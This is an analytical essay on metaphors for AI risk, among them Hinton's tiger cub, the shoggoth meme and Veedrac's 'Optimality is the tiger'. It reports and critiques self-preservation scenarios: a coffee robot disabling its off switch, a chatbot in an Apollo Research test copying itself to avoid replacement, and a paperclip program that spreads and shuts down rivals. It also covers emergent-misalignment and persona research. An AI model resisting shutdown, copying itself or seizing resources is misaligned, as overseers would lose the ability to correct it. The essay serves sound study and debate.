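Hinton's own recommendations are milder than the fourth step, "give it up". In the June 2025 podcast he said that people will not stop developing AI because it is "too good for too many things". On CBS he asked companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. In September 2026 he called for independent evaluators and said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, though two months later Kennedy places him among those who want to slow development. The tiger cub metaphor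 leaves out the reason for these compromises, which is that AI is useful. The cub's owner gives up only a cute pet, whereas a hospital that gave up AI might lose a better way of diagnosing patients.

The tiger is also dangerous because of its physical strength, whereas Hinton worries about a system more intelligent than its keepers. Zoos can keep tigers safely because keepers are more intelligent than tigers. Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans* reports a closer comparison from early 2025, in which Hinton said that an adult could easily persuade a group of three-year-olds to hand over power by promising them free candy for a week. Readers who think of a tiger will probably want a stronger cage, while those who think of the three-year-olds may worry that the system will persuade someone to let it out.

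### Owls, gorillas and chickens

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows. Tired of building nests, they decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them, look after their young and watch for the cat. One sparrow suggests they first learn how to tame an owl. Another replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look for one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished, with the few who stay behind trying to work out how to tame owls without one to practice on.

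The fable is a better guide to policy than the tiger cub because the sparrows have a good reason to want an owl. It also presents timing as the main problem, since the flock may come back with an egg before anyone knows what to do with it. The sparrows have no owl to practice on, but researchers now have plenty of weaker AI systems to practice on, though what works on those may fail on stronger ones.

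In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell compared humans facing more intelligent AI to gorillas facing humans. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas' survival now depends on people. Most people have nothing against gorillas, but people clear forests for timber, farmland and minerals. Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, however, AI developers know they are making something new and can influence what it will be like.

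In the June 2025 podcast, excerpted in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". The line is memorable, but chickens are a strange example of a species facing extinction, since there are more than 20 billion of them because people eat them and their eggs. People would end up like chickens only if AI had a use for something that only people can supply.

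These images describe different causes of harm. In predation, the stronger animal gains from the harm itself, as a tiger does when it eats. In competition, both sides want the same thing and the stronger one takes it. In indifference, the stronger side is pursuing something else and gives no weight to what happens to the weaker one. The causes suggest different policies:

| Cause of harm | Example | Policy it suggests |
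| --- | --- | --- |
| Predation | A tiger or an owl eats whoever raised it | Cage the animal, remove its appetite or don't raise it |
| Competition | People and gorillas need the same land | Limit the AI's access to computers, money and other resources |
| Indifference | An AI pursues its goal at people's expense | Train it to give weight to people's welfare, and test whether it does |

Hinton's recent explanations mostly describe an AI that is indifferent to people. In the September 2026 interview that Ma reports, he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realize that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. The first agent kills deliberately, but not out of hunger or a grudge. Intelligence is a limited safeguard, because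 an AI can understand what people meant without caring about it. Hinton said that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving "whatever goal you give them".

Hinton has also described how competition could give AI something like animal drives. According to Heren, he imagined one AI with a slight desire to make more copies of itself. Such systems would compete, and the survivors would acquire the traits that humans evolved in small warring bands, such as loyalty to the group and a willingness to harm outsiders. In May 2026 he extended this argument to companies. He thought their race to build the smartest AI would produce beings that are not nice to us.

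Hinton's scenario is possible, but selection favors whatever gets copied. At present, companies mostly decide which models to copy, and they prefer models that finish tasks and that customers like. This rewards being useful, and perhaps seeming friendly, more than it rewards fighting. The scenario becomes more plausible if AI systems can copy themselves without permission.

### A mother and an alien

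In August 2025 Hinton told a conference that companies should give AI "maternal instincts", proposing a relationship in which the stronger side does no harm (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

Hinton's image of AI as a mother keeps the tiger's superior strength but changes its motive and drops the idea that people must stay in charge. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother," he said in an interview that Zhao (2025) described in December. This would arguably count as a takeover by the definition Hinton used on CBS, because a baby influences its mother but doesn't run the household. Mothers also constantly overrule babies for their own good, and unlike real babies, the people in this image never grow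 up.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to train into an AI anything as dependable as maternal care, which evolution produced, as it did the tiger's hunting. Hinton has a better answer to the worry that an AI might rewrite its own code to remove the instinct. Most mothers would not switch off their concern for their children even if that made life easier, because they don't want the children to come to harm. In general, an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, since a later version with different goals would no longer pursue them. That makes a caring AI more stable, but it would make an uncaring AI just as hard to correct.

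"Alien beings" became Hinton's most prominent image in late 2026. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, quotes him telling the *Guardian* in October that people have only a couple of years to adapt to them. His use of the two images overlapped. He had called AI an alien technology before the CBS interview, and he was still using the tiger cub in September 2026.

The alien image avoids the tiger image's most doubtful claim, because an alien need not be hungry. It also gives less guidance, because nobody has experience of dealing with aliens. Hinton told Kennedy that there is a real problem if a superintelligent AI sees people as an obstacle to what it wants, and that researchers should work out how to "share the planet" with it. The October letter that he and about 400 other scientists signed is much more concrete, and comes closer to confining AI than anything he proposed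 when he introduced the tiger. It calls for a global organization that would decide how securely developers must confine models with hacking abilities, and would keep a record of failures.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the word "beings", replying that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg comments that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. That would be true only if the danger depended on AI having experiences, and in the carbon dioxide example it does not. Similarly, an agent that deletes a hospital's records does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Hinton partly invites the confusion, since the abstract of his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, treats doubts about AI's emotions and genuine desires as part of the reason the public is not more scared.

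### Would an AI want to dominate or survive?

Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, thinks these fears confuse intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They said humans seek status and fear death because evolution favored ancestors who did, and nobody has to build those drives into a machine. In 2025, Thompson reported LeCun's similar view that designers would have to put bad intentions into AI on purpose.

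This is a strong objection to the tiger comparison, but Hinton's main argument does not rely on inherited drives. He told Thompson that to travel from Switzerland to North America, you first have to get to an airport. That is a subgoal, something you want only because it helps with something else. An agent that can form subgoals may find that staying switched on and gaining more power help with almost any task. Hinton called this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself in the same answer, saying "It's not an instinct."

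Russell's standard example is a robot that fetches coffee and cannot do so if it is dead. Suppose the robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee, and there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. It can disable the switch, but the extra effort lowers its chance of success by one percentage point:

- leave the switch alone: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95
- disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

A robot that picks the plan with the highest chance of success disables its off switch, even if it doesn't fear death or want to rule anyone.

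The result depends on coffee being the robot's only goal. If the designers subtract a penalty of more than 0.04 for touching the switch, the robot leaves it alone. In the June 2025 podcast, Hinton paraphrased LeCun as saying that people will build AI systems "to be obedient", which amounts to including such a penalty. But developers can't simply write one into a language model. They reinforce behavior that scores well and hope the model learns the rule they intended. A model might learn not to touch the switch and still copy itself to another computer.

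Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the assumption that intelligent agents behave this way. In the April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, she points out that a person asked for coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources. Her example shows that intelligence does not force anyone to pursue a single goal at any cost. But people hold back partly because they have many other goals, including staying out of prison and on good terms with their neighbors. Whether a trained model has comparable goals depends on its training. Getting coffee is also a small errand, for which gaining more power is hardly worth the trouble. Power would be more useful to an agent told to run a company for ten years.

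Mitchell adds that nobody worries about Sora, an AI that makes videos, trying to avoid being shut off. She thinks people worry about chatbots because chatbots use language so well. The comparison does expose a bias, but the argument about subgoals applies to agents, which keep choosing actions and seeing the results, whereas Sora returns a video and stops.

In the same essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes the deeper objection that only something like a living body can really care about surviving, because it must keep maintaining itself or fall apart. A chatbot's words don't affect whether the chatbot continues to exist. He concludes that survival can't be a mere subgoal, and that a machine that cared about it would be a poor servant. He used to tell students that they couldn't send such a robot to Mars because it would find the trip too risky.

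He may be right about caring, but a chess program protects its king from an opponent without caring about the king. An agent could similarly resist being turned off without a will to live.

### Huang's attack on the forecast

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's 10% estimate on a podcast in September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him saying that it was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions are "hurtful", for instance because they could discourage young people from going to college. He also called the track record of people who make such predictions "horrible".

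Hinton largely concedes the first point. He had told CNN a month earlier that estimates like his were a wild guess. But if the evidence is too weak to support 10%, it is also too weak to support a figure close to zero. According to Constantin, Hinton replied to Huang that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. That is a reason for caution, but it assumes the 10% figure is right. Like the tiger cub, the bus example also makes refusal easy, since a passenger can usually wait for the next bus.

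Hinton's track record gives Huang some support. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he admitted in the Digital Watch session that he was off by about a factor of three. But he also told the *Guardian* that rogue agents communicating among themselves, which sounded like science fiction to people a few years ago, had since become real. These two examples are weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

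People deciding how to talk about AI can fairly consider the harm to students, but that harm doesn't affect whether the warning is true. Hinton and Huang also disagree less about policy than their quarrel suggests. In the same interview, Huang said that AI labs should not ship systems they can't control. This is close to the rule that a tiger's owner should first be sure it is safe, although Huang would presumably accept less evidence of control than Hinton would.

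### Stories that reflect their tellers

Other critics explain the fear by looking at who spreads it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 *Prospect* essay, Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. He says its leaders cultivate a myth of geniuses whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant. He thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

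Ball is right that building a technology does not make someone an authority on whether it will end humanity. But the industry's influence cannot explain the whole fear, because the fear is older. Ball cites Bostrom's book from 2014, and Mitchell says the argument about subgoals has been around for perhaps 30 years. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The other side's motives can also be questioned, since Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on, and NDTV reports that Hinton essentially called him a profiteer.

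The *Quanta* essay has stronger evidence because it checks the stories against the original records. In July 2025, Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that it really did not want to be shut down. According to the essay, transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, show that the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". They had also given it an email explaining how to copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in an Anthropic report.

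Because of those instructions, the test is weak evidence about how chatbots ordinarily behave. It is better evidence for the argument about subgoals, because the quoted instructions were about renewable energy and did not tell the chatbot to survive. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI will trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to". But people use agents by giving them goals and pressing them to succeed. Three months after the essay appeared, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also carrying out an assigned task. Mitchell allows for this kind of danger, saying that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it is "just role-playing".

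Mitchell also cites the writer Ted Chiang, who thinks that people have modeled the single-minded AI on the corporation, which pursues shareholder value whatever the consequences and resists attempts to turn it off. Chiang may well be right about where the image comes from, but that is an odd reason to dismiss the danger, because on his account a corporation behaves this way without hunger or an evolved fear of death. The comparison is imperfect, since the people who run corporations do have ambitions.

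## The shoggoth: an image from inside the AI industry

Hinton uses the tiger cub to explain his fears to the public. The shoggoth, a monster holding up a smiling mask, comes from people who build and study language models, and it expresses more specific claims about how those models work.

### From horror fiction to laptop stickers

In H. P. Lovecraft's horror story *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931, shoggoths are shapeless masses of cells that an ancient alien species created as servants. They could take whatever form a task required, but they eventually rebelled and destroyed their makers. *the llm shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, points out that Lovecraft gave the rebels no motive and that they went on imitating their dead masters' voices and carvings. The comparison with language models is closer than the shoggoth's monstrous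 appearance suggests, since both take instructions in words and imitate their makers.

*Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, by Goujon and Ricci, traces the word's use for AI to 2015, when Google's DeepDream software turned ordinary photos into creatures with too many eyes and a Reddit user asked whether it had created a shoggoth. On December 30, 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest applied the word to the model itself, rather than to its images, in a crude drawing of two shoggoths. One is labeled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model. The other is labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and has a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the part of post-training that reinforces answers human raters prefer.

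The artist told the journalist Kevin Roose that the creature stood for a kind of thinking that people can't follow, and that it did not have to be evil or sentient. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) quotes this explanation from Roose's *New York Times* report of May 2023.

In February 2023 another user, @anthrupad, drew a labeled version of the shoggoth in which the monster stands for pretraining, a human face for training on example answers, and the smiley for RLHF. In March 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this version to explain how companies train language models. Goujon and Ricci studied 1,271 posts on X and concluded that sharing the image showed that people belonged to the community that understood it and helped them explain the technology to outsiders.

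Roose had noticed the creature on an AI executive's laptop. The executive called it "the most important meme in A.I.", according to an excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). The meme has lasted unusually long for an internet joke. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a video for his course on post-training, Lambert calls it necessary lore and shows shoggoth stickers from a party at a major AI conference in December 2025.

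### Three claims in one drawing

As a statement about technology, the drawing makes three claims:

- The pretrained model is the creature, and it contains far more than the friendly assistant.
- The mask is thin, so post-training changes the model's manners and little else.
- The creature has a nature of its own, perhaps with its own goals, and the mask hides it.

Few researchers would dispute that a model has to represent many kinds of people to predict how a speech, a quarrel or a villain's threat continues. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user who chats with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

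### How thin is the mask?

Much of the case for a thin mask comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on many others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions registered in advance.

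In *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, Berg and Rosenblatt (2025) describe repeating the experiment in 20 minutes for $10. They then asked the model more than 10,000 questions about the future it wanted for various groups of people, and some answers called for wiping those groups out. They conclude that the shoggoth's "face paint" comes off easily, and that further post-training would only put makeup on a monster.

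Two findings do not fit this explanation. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. If training on the code had simply removed the model's safety training, it should have done so in both cases. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced the effect in models that had never had safety training.

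Marks and colleagues have a better explanation. Someone who slips a security hole into a customer's code without being asked is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. When a student requests the same code for a security course, providing it doesn't suggest malice.

Measurements inside the models support them. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona" feature. The model behaved worse when they strengthened it and better when they weakened it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its pretraining data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the persona-related part of the activity during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and that injecting it into an untouched model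 caused broad misalignment.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the harmful training also damages the model's ability to portray distinct characters, so the change may be more than a switch from one character to another.

Berg and Rosenblatt are therefore right that the ugly material was in the model before it was trained on insecure code. But that doesn't show that the material is the model's true self, just as writing a convincing murderer doesn't show that a novelist is a murderer at heart.

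How well developers can repair the damage is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with a few hundred harmless examples, which suggests that the bad character can be removed about as easily as the good one. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found such repairs can hide the problem. Their models passed general tests and still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original harmful training. The good behavior was a mask, as in the drawing, but it covered the result of recent training rather than the model's original nature.

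Marks and colleagues report that most of a model's internal features carry over from the pretrained model after ordinary post-training. In one study, fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained version. This does not necessarily mean the mask is thin, because even a few new features can matter a great deal, and these include features for refusing requests. The researchers also warn that current tools may be better at finding old features than new ones.

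Their coin-flip experiment suggests that post-training goes deeper than the Assistant's manners. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would solve a dice problem, one of its preferred tasks, and tails meant that it would calculate how to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's words, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. If we count only those two answers, the probability of the preferred outcome is

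0.88 / (0.88 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

The researchers tried 50 variations, including some where tails was the pleasant outcome. The post-trained model consistently favored the side that led to its preferred task, while the pretrained model usually gave each side about 50%.

A defender of the drawing could answer that the creature itself has acquired these preferences, but then it would want what the Assistant wants, and the mask would hide little.

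In other contexts, post-training has little visible effect. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it produced the settings of a programming notebook, as though the sentence came from such a file. The text was not in the Assistant's voice, but it showed no sign of a goal.

### Is there a creature behind it?

People in the industry sometimes treat a chatbot's strangest answers as a view of the shoggoth. After a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", according to *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023).

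But artificial minds in films and novels usually want to be free. Marks and colleagues give a similar example. They wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, which are the standard example in stories about an AI takeover. The model had probably produced a goal that suited the character.

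Researchers have also tried to remove the mask directly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes experiments that push a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with the Assistant. Llama 3.3 70B, playing a role the researchers had assigned, then denied being a language model and drifted towards another persona, a mystical one.

The forum user Robert_AIZI had suggested this in March 2023 in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, which proposes that there may be only masks. In the comments, he asked for evidence of a goal that a model pursues whichever character it plays, as an actor might seek fame in every role. Lambert quotes the writer Gwern's reply that masks don't compute anything, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. That is true, but whatever does the computing need not have a goal of its own.

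*Where is the Mind?* (2026) observes that two of the masks, the Assistant and the "evil" persona from the misalignment experiments, are stable and recur without prompting, unlike a character that a model plays for one story.

Marks and colleagues set out several possibilities, with the shoggoth at one extreme:

| View | What is behind the Assistant | Can it override the Assistant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
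| Masked shoggoth | A model with alien goals of its own | Yes, and it could drop the act completely |
| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Yes, for reasons a person could understand |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character answers | Only by switching characters |
| Operating system | A simulator without goals | No |

The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer as Bob when asked about the Olympics and as Alice otherwise. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lies. Someone who studied only the characters' honesty or looked only for a scheming monster would miss this.

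Marks and colleagues say that their observations don't settle which view is right, but they think the poem about cats counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view and the coin flips count against treating the model as a pure predictor.

Their argument about the future is a stronger objection to the drawing. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so this kind of training can produce goal-directed behavior without any pretraining. The more reinforcement learning developers use, the more chances there are for goals that belong to no character. If a hidden agent ever develops in a language model, it may come from post-training, which the drawing represents as a harmless smiley. Willison (2025) quotes a version of the image that is closer to this view, in which the shoggoth is the text generator and wants only to write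 whatever will probably please the raters.

This had not visibly happened by early 2026. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that the Assistant's character had become a worse guide to their models' behavior.

### Markets and bureaucracies as older monsters

Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi, a statistician, keep the shoggoth image but reject the idea that it hides a mind. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), the longer version of their argument, describes markets and state bureaucracies as the first shoggoths, which process more information than any individual could understand and have no human purpose. On this account, language models are newer shoggoths, and behind the mask is an enormous quantity of things that people have said and written. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), published on Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi compares a language model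 to a library catalog.

This reading suggests a different policy from the original drawing. Governments set rules for the people who trade in a market and compensate some of those it hurts, without looking for hidden motives in the market itself. Seen this way, the important decisions about AI are who owns the systems, whose writing they use and who can appeal against their output.

A library catalog is a good comparison for a pretrained model but not for an agent, which can take actions such as breaking into other people's computers. A bureaucracy fits an agent better because it takes actions that none of its clerks intended. The historian Antoinette Burton offers another political reading in *the octopus is back* (2024). According to Burton, the octopus became popular because it combines an otherworldly intelligence with tentacles that let it master vast territory, which makes it an image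 of empire.

### What the image does to engineers' priorities

If a model's good manners are only a mask, as the drawing suggests, its polite answers are weak evidence that it is safe, and researchers should examine its internal workings instead. Berg and Rosenblatt draw this conclusion and want new methods that shape a model's "core". They write that they have presented their results to senators and White House staff, but that doesn't show that the image persuaded any of them.

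The team at Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, says "shoggoth" instead of "LLM" in everyday conversation, according to a comment on the LessWrong post about Lovecraft. The word reminds them that they are working with alien entities they don't fundamentally understand or trust, whereas saying "I asked Claude" encourages them to think of a person. The comment is the clearest statement by people in the field that they use the image deliberately to manage their own judgment. But Lightcone does not train language models, and the comment mentions no decision that the word has changed.

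Stronger evidence that the shoggoth has influenced AI research is hard to find. Researchers wear the stickers and teach the diagram, but none of these sources quotes an engineer who chose a project because of the image. Research on the insides of neural networks also predates the drawing. Christopher Olah, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, helped write the 2015 Google study that led to DeepDream. The image may have made such work easier to explain or fund, but nobody has measured whether it did.

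The shoggoth makes looking inside models seem more urgent, but the case for doing so holds without the image, and inspection would be less likely to succeed if the image were accurate. Marks and colleagues expect inspection to work because the Assistant's traits resemble human ones, so researchers know what to look for. They can collect examples of people deceiving each other, find the pattern of activity that goes with deception, and check whether it appears when the Assistant answers. Researchers would not have this starting point with a truly alien mind.

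The two pictures differ more over whether to work on a model's character. Marks and colleagues recommend training on stories about admirable AI systems and paying attention to what each training example implies about the Assistant. They would rather train a model to say that it can't reveal its instructions than to deny having any, because training on a false denial rewards dishonesty. Somebody who believes the character is a thin mask would object that this training changes only the mask. The 2026 forum post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* raises this worry. The experiments on emergent misalignment support working on character, since they show that a model's apparent character affects its behavior far outside the training task, but they don't show that this work is enough.

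The novelist Bruce Sterling made the opposite claim about priorities in a 2023 essay excerpted in *Folk stories are never facts*. He wrote that hardly anybody wants to deal with the raw model because it is too tangled and expensive to understand, so the money goes into a cuter mask. He gave no figures. Both claims could be true of different people, since a company's product team and its safety researchers can see the same drawing but have different jobs.

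### Frightening stories as training data

Models can also be trained on stories about dangerous AI, because developers use text from the web. A description alone can be enough to change a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

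They also cite the most direct test of how frightening text affects a model, by Tice and colleagues (2026). The finished assistant behaved worse when a larger share of its pretraining text described badly behaved AI, and better when a larger share described well-behaved AI.

A second study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that cause emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from the same content did. The two studies differ in the stage of training and in whether the texts were about AI, and either difference could explain the results. Together they suggest that the amount and form of the text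 matter, and that a few alarming articles are unlikely to have much effect.

Bing's chatbot, internally named Sydney, is an example of a persona that spread through text about it, as people wrote a great deal about its outbursts. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects 4,536 texts from 12 models, most of them trained after those outbursts became famous. The prompt "You are Sydney" was enough to call up the character. This shows that later models can play Sydney on request, which is much less worrying than if they did so unprompted.

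None of these studies tested writing about shoggoths. The concern is at least coherent, because on the persona account a model learns what an AI assistant is partly from what people have written about AI assistants, and some of that writing describes the assistant as a monster in disguise. Anthropic's remedy is to add better stories, without asking anyone to stop telling the frightening ones.

### Monsters without makers

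Daniel Stone objects to such images because they don't tell listeners who should act. In *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk at Cambridge, Stone (2024) describes his analysis of 300,000 words about AI from speakers in the European Union, Britain and the United States, including politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public. He argues that a persuasive account has to say who is doing what, why and how, and that listeners or opponents will fill any gaps it leaves.

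One of Stone's examples comes from an advocacy organization he does not name. In a few sentences, the passage describes social media wrapping its tentacles around society and holding people hostage, a creepy face hiding behind AI's good news, and behind that face another monster, which is growing and may entangle itself with society again. The passage is alarming, but it mentions nobody who built the monster, profits from it or could restrain it. Stone adds that the images compete, so no single picture forms.

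He thinks this helps the companies. Industry speakers consistently describe AI as a race, while advocates often describe a war but can't agree on the enemy. Most people distrust technology executives but don't consider them evil enough to fight, so they settle on a foreign power such as China as the enemy. The industry's argument that its own country must win the race then sounds sensible.

If Stone is right, people who use monster images to argue for caution may be increasing support for speed. But his sample mainly shows what people said, not whether one group's images caused another group's opinions. His passage about monsters is a single condensed example, and he doesn't report how often advocates talk this way. He also makes the Addison crime experiment sound stronger than it was by using phrases such as "we must tame our streets", which go well beyond the few words the researchers varied.

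His criticism fits the best-known shoggoth drawings, which show a creature and a mask but not the people who trained the creature or added the mask. In a variant from January 2023, however, ChatGPT's speech bubble attributes its behavior to its creators, which Goujon and Ricci read as an accusation against OpenAI. Lovecraft's story also includes the shoggoths' makers, who decided to breed servants they could not control. Someone who uses the image to argue for inspecting AI models would still have to say which companies train them and which agency should inspect them.

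## "Optimality is the tiger": a predator image for optimization

People who picture AI as a tiger cub or a shoggoth tend to look for the danger in what the system wants. In 2022 Veedrac, a pseudonymous member of the LessWrong forum, published *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story about an AI system that wants nothing but could still kill everyone. In the title, the tiger is the search for very good answers, not the AI system. About 50 other posts and comments link to the story, the latest from June 2026.

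Veedrac was responding to a debate that the writer Scott Alexander describes in *Practically-A-Book Review*. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested an AI system that writes plans but does not carry them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, replied that such a planner is "one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. A shell command tells a computer to run something, so Yudkowsky meant that somebody only has to connect the plan to a machine that executes it.

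### A request for paperclips

The system in Veedrac's story is a text predictor with better intuition than any human. Its owner has several reasons to think it is safe. Training never rewarded the model for gathering resources, so it doesn't want them. It has no memory and can think coherently for only about ten seconds, in human terms, before each output, so it can't make long plans. It also doesn't know that it is a particular machine in a particular place.

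The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that does three things:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs all of that code.

Veedrac explains this answer without assuming that the model was plotting. The model only had to recognize that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful expert would use one. But the program is a crude agent, because it tries one action after another to reach a goal.

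In the story the owner doesn't run the program, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened if they had. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen annoying orders for paperclips. In the worst case, one copy of the model detects that the copies are badly coordinated and writes a better program to manage them. The improved program spreads to other computers, keeps its results in a database and shuts down rival versions. The model is no more intelligent than before, but the programs around it have become a powerful system for getting paperclips, and Veedrac writes that it "killed you because it was optimised."

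A crash is the most likely of these outcomes for the program as printed. The program stores each idea under the name SUGGESTION but looks it up under SUGESTION, so every request for code would leave out the idea. This is presumably Veedrac's typo, and a capable model could fix it, but the worst case would still require many more steps to work.

A larger gap comes earlier in the story, because pretraining selects parameters that predict text well rather than plans that produce many paperclips. A perfect predictor would give the answer that a person would probably have written, and people seldom write the most effective answer possible. Veedrac bridges the gap by supposing that training leaves the model with "a small sliver of general optimality", and concedes that nothing selected for answers so much better than the training text. One reader objected that general optimality is a fake concept,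 since no method does well on every conceivable problem. Veedrac replied that a system can still become both more general and better at what it does. That is true, but it leaves open how far a text predictor would go in that direction. Post-training makes the story more plausible, because it does reward answers that people or automatic tests score highly.

### A predator without hunger

The danger in Veedrac's story comes from optimization, without the hunger or malice usually associated with a predator. Engineers who took the shoggoth drawing as a guide and searched the story's text predictor for a secret goal would find none and might approve it. Veedrac compares the danger to that of nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. People studied physics and biology for reasons other than ending humanity, and their success put these weapons within reach.

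Veedrac also separates danger from agency. A dog has goals and acts on them, so it is an agent, but in Veedrac's view that doesn't make it dangerous. A very effective plan can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it never acts.

Even a real predator may hunt without much of a plan, as in the example of a cat that Yudkowsky used in the debate Alexander describes. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and evolution has made similar adjustments over many generations. The cat's habits therefore all serve to catch mice, although no part of its brain needs to search through possible plans. The cat in this example is a product of optimization, whereas the tiger in Veedrac's title stands for optimization itself.

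In "Optimality is the tiger", Veedrac writes that neither the agent nor the model is trying to kill anyone, and that the cause is "optimality just going off and breaking things". The tiger image brings back some of that intent by giving a process the habits of an animal. A tiger chooses its own prey and hunts unprompted, whereas a search has no target until somebody chooses a measure, and it stops when the computer stops running it. People also decide how many options to compare and what equipment to connect to the result. The title leaves out these people, who could act differently.

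"Optimality" is also a misleading name for the danger. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't over-optimize things* distinguishes "proxy optimization", a search for whatever scores best on a stand-in measure, from the optimality of the actual outcome. Veedrac is describing proxy optimization in this sense, because a plan that was really optimal for the person who wanted paperclips would leave that person alive.

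The teeth cause a different problem. Veedrac doesn't think that keeping AI systems from acting as agents would make people fairly safe, but the title suggests it would, because a tiger without teeth is much less dangerous. In Veedrac's examples, when the owner forbids the model to call itself, the model recommends calling another one. When the owner only wants advice on building a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating machines that somebody could turn into a weapon.

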